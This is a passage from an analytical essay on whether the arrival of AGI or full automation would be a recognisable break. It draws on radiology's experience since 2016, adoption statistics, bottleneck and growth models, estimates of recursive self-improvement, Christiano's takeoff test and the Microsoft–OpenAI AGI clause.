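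Machines settle only about one call in 39, but this understates their influence. Some catchers are good at "framing", catching a pitch in a way that makes the umpire more likely to call a strike. TSN (2026) reported that framing was worth nearly 20% less to the best catchers early in the 2026 season than the year before. Umpires also "do not like it" when the cameras overrule them by less than a tenth of an inch, according to the Philadelphia catcher J.T. Realmuto.

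Baseball may eventually follow tennis and automate every call, but the technology doesn't require it to. The league trusts the cameras to settle disputes because they are accurate, but their accuracy doesn't explain why umpires still make the other 97% of calls.

### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10%, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. Their average pay rose 9% to $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 employers had 7,469 openings, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment in radiology will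 grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% across all occupations (GRASP Lab, *This job has become the ultimate case study*, 2026).

The economist Joshua Gans, who was at the conference, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training people, because the advice could be bad even if the prediction was good. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

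Even the narrower prediction has come true only in part. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the researcher Deena Mousa writes that a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists in 2017. General-purpose models have done worse on difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, by Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025), tested diagnosis on 50 hard images. Four radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, the same group reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) that Gemini 3.0 Pro had reached 51%. A 2026 version of the test has 200 cases and also measures whether a model can identify cases beyond its ability. According to The Decoder, human experts scored 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models scored 758. Because the experts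 earned less than half of the points, the test is weak evidence about routine scans, where AI may already be as good as they are.

Models also tend to perform worse in hospitals than in tests. Mousa reports that a model's performance can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on data from other hospitals. Of the models in 2024 whose developers stated the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Most models also handle only one question about one kind of image, so a radiologist would need dozens to cover a day's work.

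Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily fix this. In 1998 American regulators approved software for detecting breast cancer on mammograms, and in 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older people, began paying extra for its use. By 2010 clinicians were using it for about 74% of mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted the software carried out 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. In a 2004 trial, specialists who worked with the software's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while those without it found 68%. The specialists using the software seem to have taken the absence of a prompt as a sign that the image showed no cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payments in 2018, so an institution can also move back towards human judgement.

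Later reviewers face a subtler form of the same problem. Nina Kottler, a radiologist quoted by Knowable Magazine (2026), watches for colleagues who accept an AI's result 99 times out of 100 when they know it is right only 95 times. Such a radiologist formally makes all 100 decisions but accepts at least four of the AI's mistakes.

Law and liability keep a person involved even where the software is good. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has much stricter requirements for software that works without a physician than for software that assists one. Makers of autonomous tools must show, for example, that the tool rejects blurry scans. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes alone, and one calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". They worry that one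 software fault could harm many patients at once. Digital Diagnostics addresses this for IDx-DR, its autonomous test for diabetic eye disease, by agreeing to cover the damages itself if a clinic follows the rules for using the test.

Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, thinks AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* answers that AI isn't ready to do so on any meaningful scale. Europe may provide a test, because Medical Brief reports that regulators there have cleared Oxipit's autonomous chest X-ray reader. If European hospitals still have a radiologist read every chest X-ray some years from now, lack of regulatory permission can't be the whole explanation.

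The most common explanation for the growth in jobs is that radiologists do more than read images. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting them, and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. That figure may be out of date, since many radiologists now work remotely and rarely meet a patient. Demand for scans has also grown. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. The broader switch to digital systems led to no lay-offs, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%.

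These last two explanations concern jobs, and we can learn little from them about who makes the judgements. Suppose AI read every scan and radiologists approved its reports, spending the time they saved on patients and extra scans. Employment could rise every year while human judgement in reading images almost disappeared. Something like this may be starting. Palmer (2026) reports in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods* that the FDA gave "breakthrough" status in 2026 to two tools that draft whole reports on chest X-rays. The status gives their makers more regular access to the agency. The FDA has not authorised either tool for sale, but some practices already use them in research studies. Louis Blankemeier, whose company makes one of them, says radiologists go from dictating reports to checking and editing them. That change would correspond to the move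 from advice to default in the claims department.

Checking an AI's work is not always quicker than doing the work yourself. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which alerts are false. Wu (2026) says in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that people can't safely delegate a task unless they understand it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. A hospital therefore can't save money simply by having less skilled people do the checking.

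### The argument that AGI is not a milestone

Radiology fits the argument that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make in their AI Snake Oil essay, published after OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which was a real milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could doubt that it had exploded and its effects were immediate. They don't expect AGI's arrival to be as obvious or its effects to be as immediate.

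Their main reason is that AI affects the economy only when people use it. Companies first have to build useful products, train workers and reorganise, and governments have to adapt laws. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. If AI follows the same pattern, little will happen in the year it crosses some threshold of ability, and nobody will have a reason to act differently when a company announces that it has built AGI.

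Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability, which is how well it can solve a given task, from its power, which is how much it can change in the world. Power depends on what people allow the system to do. However capable an AI becomes, it can't fully replace a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people. They conclude that OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than a property of the AI. Nobody could test for it in a laboratory, so we could tell only in retrospect whether a system had been AGI.

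This is a good argument against expecting upheaval on the day of an announcement. Wimbledon took 18 years to go from electronic challenges to electronic calls, although it had only one question to automate. The argument is less convincing as evidence that AI will take decades to spread. New technology can spread quickly once an institution has decided to use it. Baseball went from no challenges to a full season of them in one year. According to Mousa, machines make 94% of decisions about whether to remove content at Facebook and 98% at Instagram. Each decision matters little, there are far too many for people to make, and no law requires a licensed moderator to sign them. Much office work is more like this than like radiology. AI companies may adopt AI fastest, since they already use it heavily in their own research.

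AI can also speed up its own adoption, which electricity could not do. It can write the software that connects it to a company's records, adapt a product to a new customer and teach the staff how to use it. More general ability can remove obstacles too. Hospitals have struggled with radiology software partly because each model answers a single question. A tool that drafts the whole report would solve that problem, but it would be harder to test. Regulators can test a model that looks for one disease, but a drafted report might contain any of thousands of findings, and Blankemeier says testing every one would be infeasible. AI can speed up the paperwork for an approval, but regulators still decide whether to grant it, and insurers decide whether to cover the AI's mistakes.

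Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of this reply. They accept that they could be wrong about AI's ability to accelerate its own development, and that such acceleration might cause some sudden effects even if wider adoption stayed slow. They add that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility, since a system could be AGI without being able to improve itself, or the reverse. They also expect people to keep moving to tasks that machines can't yet do, which makes human work a "moving target". Radiologists have done this so far, but people can keep doing it only while such tasks exist.

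### What the adoption figures count

The best-known measures of AI adoption don't count how many human judgements AI has replaced. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 cites the survey's finding that the share of firms saying yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The share has surely risen since. But an insurer where one clerk uses a chatbot to polish letters counts the same as an insurer where software settles every claim. The share could therefore reach 100% without any firm handing over a decision, or stay at 10% while the firms already using AI handed over all of theirs.

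The Economic Index classifies what people ask Claude to do as either automation, in which the user hands over a task, or augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together. In the same report, 77% of use through the interface that businesses build into their own software was automation, compared with about half in the chat app. This is closer to a measure of delegation, but it doesn't cover what happens after Claude answers. If the insurer's software asks Claude for an estimate, the request counts as automation even if an assessor then spends an hour checking the result. An assessor who discusses a claim with Claude at length and then accepts whatever it recommends has in effect let Claude make the decision, but the conversation counts as augmentation. The index also doesn't show whether a person used to do the work, and it covers only one company's model.

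Surveys of a single profession have the same weakness. A 2024 investigation estimated that 48% of radiologists use AI, but a radiologist who uses it to sort the day's scans by urgency still makes every diagnosis. The insurer could learn more by recording how often its assessors change the software's estimates, but a low figure could mean either that the estimates are good or that the assessors have stopped checking them. To find out which, the insurer would have to add some wrong estimates deliberately and count how many the assessors catch.

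## Whether full replacement would cause a visible break

Even if replacement takes decades, it could end suddenly. Suppose settling a large claim takes the insurer's staff 100 hours, and software can do any part of the work a hundred times faster. Automating the first hour raises output by about 1%. Once the software does everything except the last hour, a claim takes about two hours, one of them human work. Automating that hour, which is no more work than the first, cuts the total to one hour and lets the department settle about twice as many claims. This is the best argument that gradual automation could end in an event people would recognise.

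### The last hour of human work

The calculation follows a formula that computer scientists call Amdahl's law:

output multiple = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Here a is the share of the work that machines do, measured by the hours people used to spend on it, and s is how many times faster the machines are. The formula adds the time people still need, 1 − a, to the time the machines need, a/s. The tasks people still do are bottleneck tasks, because faster machines cannot shorten them.

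The formula assumes that every claim needs every task, that the tasks are done one after another, that machines are equally fast at all of them, and that the remaining people work no faster than before. It also leaves out what the machines cost and whether anyone wants the extra output.

The result is very different if tasks can stand in for one another. Suppose an agency sells written advertisements and drawn ones, and its clients don't mind which they get. If machines replace its staff hour for hour, the output multiple is

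(1 − a) + a × s

This assumes that each task adds to output separately, and that clients will take any amount of whatever the machines make. With machines a hundred times faster than people, the two formulas give these multiples:

| Share automated | Every task is needed | Tasks can stand in for one another |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 51 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 50 | 99 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

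Suppose the automated share rises by one percentage point a year for a century. If every task is needed, output grows by 1% in the first year, 2% a year around the halfway point, 10% in the year after the share reaches 90%, and 99% in the final year. If tasks can stand in for one another, the same growth rates occur in reverse order, so the break comes at the beginning.

History looks more like the first case. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones notes that US growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, while machines took over a great deal of work. He adds that we have access to 100 million times more transistors than people did in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. By the first formula, machines that did half of the work would only double output, even if they were 100 million times faster than people.

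The size of the final jump depends on s, the speed of machines relative to people. Going from 99% to 100% automation multiplies output by 0.99 + 0.01s. That is 1.01 if machines are twice as fast as people, about 2 if they are a hundred times faster, and about 101 if they are 10,000 times faster. Because AI's abilities are uneven, machines will probably be far ahead at most tasks by the time they can do the last one, which seems to make a large jump more likely.

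However, the last handover saves time only if machines are faster at that task. If the software takes an hour to do the last hour of human work, a claim still takes about two hours. AI tends to be fast at office work before it is good at it, as GPT-5 was on GDPval, but a robot that had just learned to inspect a damaged car might be no quicker than an assessor. A sharp break is therefore more likely if the last bottleneck is office work than if it is physical work.

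There also has to be demand for the extra output. An insurer that can settle twice as many claims won't receive twice as many, because the number of claims depends on how many accidents drivers have. If that number stays the same, the final step reduces the work from 2% of the original hours to 1%, and policyholders might not notice the difference in their premiums.

### Steady growth with almost everything automated

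*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) builds bottlenecks into a model of the whole economy. It treats tasks as "weak links", meaning that plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share approaches 100% without reaching it, yet growth settles at about 2% a year and workers still earn around two-thirds of national income. Automated goods become so cheap that they make up only a third of the economy's output by value, while the few tasks left to people become expensive. Wages rise about as fast as output.

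In such an economy, growth and wages would look ordinary even when machines did 99.9% of the tasks. But the simulation assumes that automation is the only form of technical progress and that it doesn't happen too quickly.

In the same framework, as long as people do any fixed fraction of the weak-link tasks, their work limits output and prevents explosive growth. Once production is fully automated, better technology raises the growth rate itself, so growth keeps accelerating. If machines do all of the research, the equations produce infinite output by a finite date. No real economy could do that, but the contrast between partial and full automation is the strongest theoretical support for treating full replacement as a milestone.

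An explosion could come earlier if tasks were easier to substitute. In an intermediate case, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, growth explodes once

σ/(1 − α) × β/(1 − φ) > 1

where α is the automated share of production, β is the automated share of research, σ measures how much new ideas raise output, and φ measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. If σ is 1, φ is 0 and machines do half of production, the left side equals 2β, so growth explodes when machines do more than half of the research. This economy would have a sharp threshold, but it would come while people still did about half of the work. Aghion and colleagues consider weak links the natural case. One reason is that if machines could easily make up for a lack of researchers, investment alone would produce explosive growth without any further automation.

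Jones and Tonetti used the history of American industries to calibrate a weak-link model. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), a blog post of their abstract, the productivity of capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than labour productivity and general productivity combined. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Their model predicts that growth will accelerate, but "remarkably" slowly, because the tasks left to people still hold back output after machines have taken over most of the others.

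The blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) disagrees with a set of scenarios, the fastest of which has growth reaching 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will happen sooner. Even 13% would be more than six times the long-run American average. Growth could therefore rise that much in 15 years without any one year standing out as the turning point.

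### Wages when computers can do everything

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, considers what happens once AI can do every kind of work, given enough computing power. He assumes computing power keeps growing without limit. Producing energy, growing food and doing science are probably bottlenecks, so the economy eventually automates them. Crafts, hospitality and other "supplementary" work may stay with people, because the economy can keep growing without more of it.

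Output then grows as fast as compute. If AI does the science as well, growth is multiplied by 1 + 1/β, where β (a different β from the one above) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With β = 2 and compute growing by 10% a year, output grows by 15% a year, which is fast but not explosive. This result differs from that of Aghion and colleagues largely because in their model extra output pays for extra machines, which produce still more output, whereas Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given.

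Workers can earn no more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. If compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, total wages are at least as high as before AGI. Labour's share of national income still falls towards zero as compute grows. When the economy has just enough compute to replace everyone's work, labour earns at most half of national income. With ten times as much compute, it earns at most 9%. If compute tripled every year, this limit would fall from half to 9% in about two years. That would be a dramatic change, but its pace would depend on the construction of data centres, and it need not begin when AI learned the last task.

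Restrepo also describes two possible transitions. If compute is scarce, employers automate a task only once they can afford the compute, and wages change smoothly. If compute is plentiful, they automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and wages can jump. A group of workers is most at risk when AI learns the last task their skills allow them to do. The insurer's lawyers might move from contracts to appeals when AI takes over contracts, and earn high wages as long as only people can decide appeals. When AI can do that too, their pay drops immediately. The lawyers would certainly notice, but the drop might hardly show in national statistics, because pay in other occupations would drop in other years.

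*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) uses separate thresholds for AI's ability and its cost. As AI improves, the share of tasks it can do rises towards 100% with diminishing returns, so going from 90% to 99% takes as much extra ability as going from zero to 90%. The cost of using AI for a task falls at the same time. If AI starts out ten times as expensive as a worker, and its cost falls at the same rate as the share of tasks it can't do, it matches the worker's cost only when it can already do 90% of the tasks.

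By the time AI is cheap enough to replace human judgement, employers have a large backlog of tasks they could hand over. In Song's model, they hand these over gradually, but the size of the backlog affects the speed of adoption. Replacement could therefore accelerate noticeably at that point, years after AI became good enough. In reality, the break would be less sharp because AI doesn't become cheap enough for every task at the same time.

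Song's model predicts that the total wage bill shrinks with the amount of human work, and that the rate of profit falls to zero as replacement becomes complete, unless new kinds of human work appear fast enough. It doesn't predict output growth. The prediction about profit depends on a strict labour theory of value, in which only human work creates new value. Most economists reject that theory, but the distinction between the two thresholds doesn't depend on it.

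### Whether AI research could be the turning point

A sharp break might come before full replacement if AI could automate AI research. Better AI would then make research faster, which would produce better AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that such a loop doesn't by itself imply runaway growth, because diminishing returns or shortages of compute, data or energy may limit it.

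Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more researchers or compute. It happens if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

1. how much research effort improves algorithms
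2. how much more capable AI adds to research effort
3. how much better algorithms add to AI's capabilities

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate the first quantity at about 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

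The true figure seems to be lower than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point, while 15% per point would require a nearly tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point.

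These figures don't rule out an acceleration. The estimate of 1 for the first quantity assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate, if everything else stayed the same. But research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also expect the contribution of each extra point to change as AI improves, and the paper finds that it has probably been rising.

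AI companies' own measures have risen quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a progression from people writing all the code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents editing whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a news article about that report, Claude wrote less than 5% of the company's code before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. By 2026 Claude wrote most of the code, and code output per person had risen eightfold. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models released in 2025.

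An eightfold increase in code doesn't necessarily make research much faster. If coding takes 30% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times faster, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speedup of only 36%. The comparison of research decisions is more relevant, because choosing what to try might remain a bottleneck. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself, and researchers still have to wait for experiments even when they choose well.

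Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This suggests that researchers find AI much more useful than before, but spending doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries.

METR has tried to measure discoveries more directly, using a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contributors had made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of human work and cost roughly $2,500, though the cost is very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they made only small contributions. The test came before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

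Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, it can at most halve the total compute needed. Cunningham and colleagues expect this kind of imbalance to produce temporary "growth spurts". Progress might also remain narrow. AI could become extremely good at optimising code, where it is easy to check whether a change works, without improving as much at the judgements an insurer needs.

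*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the speed of the feedback depends on the delay before an improvement makes research more productive. If every new model takes a year to train and deploy, even strong feedback can't produce an explosion in a week. The feedback can be strong while many people still take part, as long as they evaluate and use AI's contributions efficiently. So the acceleration could begin before AI replaces the last researcher, or fail to begin afterwards if new ideas become hard enough to find.

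Researchers would also struggle to notice when the feedback became strong enough to accelerate progress. The rate of progress falls slowly when the product is 0.99 and rises slowly when it is 1.01. If the product kept rising, the acceleration would eventually be obvious, but researchers would have to work out afterwards when it had started.

### Christiano's test

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for whether AI's economic impact arrives slowly or quickly. According to AI Impacts, he calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, far above anything the world economy has sustained. "Slow" therefore means only that people would have some warning in the economic data.

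*A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI could improve gradually and still have little effect on total output until shortly before it transformed the economy. In a reply, the test's author considers a simple case in which AI can fully substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. If human output is 1, total output first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about 0.01, so the total rose from 1.01 to 2 over those four years. With a little growth in human output, this is just enough for a four-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow.

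If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.5 to 3. The total had grown by only about 50% over the previous four years, so takeoff is fast. The boundary between slow and fast takeoff is close to a tripling of AI output each year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, so takeoff could easily be either slow or fast by this test. But revenue is only a rough guide to the value of what AI produces.

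The test's author originally gave fast takeoff a 30% chance, then raised this to 40–50% in the reply, mostly for cases near the boundary. The more people and AI can produce together beyond the sum of what they could produce separately, the slower he expects takeoff to be. Another participant thinks this effect is negligible, because slow humans would hold AI back, as in Amdahl's law, and leaving them out would bring large advantages.

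A takeoff that counts as slow can still end abruptly. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. The post compares this to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but not safe to ski down.

Suppose employers adopted AI immediately, the automated share rose evenly over those three years, and machines were a hundred times faster than people. Output would go from 1.2 times its original level to 1.9, then 3.6, then 100 under the bottleneck formula. This would count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test because output would more than double before the final year, even though it would rise 27-fold in the final year. Adoption would surely take longer in practice, which would spread out the jump.

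### If some tasks stay human

The jump at the end of the bottleneck formula never happens if people keep some of the work. If every claim still needs one hour of human work, the insurer can never settle more than 100 times as many claims as before, however fast its software becomes. Physical work could limit output in this way for a long time, since robots may be slow, expensive or scarce.

A preference for human service usually wouldn't prevent the break. If diners want human waiters, restaurants can't fully automate, but this doesn't slow down drug research or chip manufacturing. In Restrepo's terms, waiting at tables is supplementary work, as are many other jobs that might stay human because people prefer it. The economy could therefore go through the break while many people still had jobs. Complete replacement wouldn't be necessary for the break, or likely to follow it.

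Regulation is different because it can require people to keep doing part of the essential work. If the law requires a licensed assessor to spend an hour on each large claim, the department stays at 50 times its original output even if the software could do everything. The break might then come on the day the law changes, which could be ten years after the software was ready.

Political opposition can also limit compute, which both the growth Restrepo describes and faster AI research depend on. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

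Economic statistics might not show a break until well after it happened. Governments publish output figures months late and then revise them, and one unusually good year could be a recovery from a recession. A commenter on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* imagines US output doubling in 15 years and then again in seven. An observer might not accept that the economy had entered a new phase until the end of the seven years.

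Price changes also make a break harder to see in output figures. Suppose AI makes half of the things people buy ten times cheaper and leaves the other half unchanged. The same income then buys about 1.8 times as much of everything. If that half becomes 10,000 times cheaper instead, the same income still buys only about twice as much. A thousandfold difference in what AI can do would look like ordinary statistical noise to anyone who had only the output figures.

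## Attempts to declare that the moment has come

Economists might recognise a break only years later, but some people need a date sooner. Suppose the insurer rents its claims software under a licence that ends when the software reaches human level, after which the supplier can charge more. The supplier might declare that the software reached that level in March, when it matched the assessors on car damage. The insurer might reply that people still decide the appeals, so the old price still applies. Both could be sincere, and a judge would find many small improvements in the records but no obvious turning point.

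Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract with a similar problem and much more money at stake.

### The AGI clause in Microsoft's contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI, but only as outperforming humans at "most" valuable work. That definition could not settle a dispute between OpenAI, which stood to gain if AGI was declared early, and Microsoft, which stood to gain if it was declared late.

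Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reportedly achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison quotes this from a December 2024 report by The Information, which relied on documents that OpenAI gave to investors.

The reported threshold was the ability to generate the profits. Accountants can't measure that directly, even though actual profit seems easier to measure than intelligence. The threshold is also a poor guide to human-level ability. A company might earn $100 billion from a chatbot that shows advertisements, and earn nothing from a highly capable system that its competitors copied and sold at cost. The figure makes more sense as protection for investors, because Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay the early investors everything they were due, regardless of what its systems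 could do by then.

Under the companies' October 2025 terms, OpenAI would still be the one to declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration (OpenAI, 2025). The panel's verdict would have given the contract a definite date. That date would have marked when the experts recognised AGI, though, and the machines might have had the same abilities for months or years before.

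The announcement didn't name the experts or give the definition they would use. The companies stated in February 2026 that the contract contained a definition and that it hadn't changed. The panel only had to respond if OpenAI made a declaration, so its task would have been easier than judging every week whether AI was at human level. It could have confirmed that AI was past the boundary without working out when AI had crossed it. However, if OpenAI had made its declaration as soon as it could defend the claim, the panel would have had to rule on a borderline case.

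The verdict also mattered less under the 2025 terms, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI. Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced another revision, which doesn't mention AGI.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
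| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |

OpenAI did not announce that the clause was gone, but it said that the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both took this to mean that the clause was gone. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* more cautiously calls the wording "an apparent reference" to the clause. The inference is safe for the payments but less so for the research methods, which the announcement doesn't mention. In September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, supported the wider reading that the whole clause was gone. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an article reporting that, when asked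 whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger.

A gradual change can trigger a contract clause if the parties agree on something to stand in for it, such as a sum of money or the verdict of a panel. Microsoft and OpenAI tried both and ended up with calendar dates, which are much harder to dispute. This is only weak evidence that AGI made a bad trigger, because the April revision also let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider, and the companies may have cared more about that than about the difficulty of defining AGI.

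### What Huang, Brockman and Altman claimed

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, declared the arrival of AGI twice in 2026. In the spring he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Popularity doesn't establish that agents can do most of what people do. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The same milestone could hardly be reached twice, so he may have meant something different by AGI in September, but he didn't define it in that statement.

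Huang also had a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, and Revell reports that another 400,000 are coming.

Brockman was more tentative. In the spring, he had said in Big Technology Podcast's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that AGI was 70–80% achieved. At Astra's launch briefing on 3 September, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but added, as TechRepublic reported, "For me personally, I do think we’re there." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Claims We’re in the ‘AGI Era’ With Release of GPT-6 Astra* quoted him as expecting people to look back in a couple of years and conclude that AGI was created at "about this time", perhaps with this model.

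Brockman also recalled, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, that OpenAI had once imagined a point in time that everyone would agree was AGI, but said it "hasn’t played out like that at all". He told reporters that AGI had instead come in bits and pieces (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*). Sam Altman had given up on the idea of a single moment by 2024, and forecast that historians would not agree on the date. Brockman told Stratechery that either the model before Astra, Astra itself or the next one would cross "most people’s AGI threshold", but did not settle on which.

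On this view, people have different thresholds, and AGI arrives when AI has passed more than half of them. Suppose that out of 100 people, 45 thought AI had reached AGI before Astra, another ten came to think so after Astra, and 30 more did after the next model. AGI would then have arrived with Astra, although three times as many people changed their minds after the next model. The date when a majority formed would be clear, but it would be a weak reason to think that Astra was the important advance.

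Brockman came closest to defining AGI when the interviewer asked whether it requires a model that keeps learning after training. He replied that the important thing is that the system can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs, and that whether it does so by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself is a detail. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call the notes a workaround, but a claims handler with no memory and excellent notes might still do the job well if the notes contained everything the handler later needed.

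Altman claimed less. In an interview before the launch, he called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and thought it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. He saw no significance in declaring it, and said people at OpenAI spoke more of a "continuous ramp". Gizmodo is suspicious because Altman had dismissed the term earlier in the year, when OpenAI needed to play down its competitors' progress, and the term became useful again when OpenAI had a new model to promote. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public. These commercial motives are a good reason to ask for a definition that others can check, though they don't make the claim false.

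By November the claims had moved beyond AGI. Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* reported that Altman told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was mostly not as smart as the smartest scientists at the start of the year, but was now "mostly smarter than them". He claimed less for office work, where he thought AI could mostly do "a lot of parts" of the jobs. These claims can both be true if AI's abilities are uneven. He also opposed a gradual handover in which people let AI decide what is best for them, so he evidently doesn't think superior ability is enough to justify replacing human judgement.

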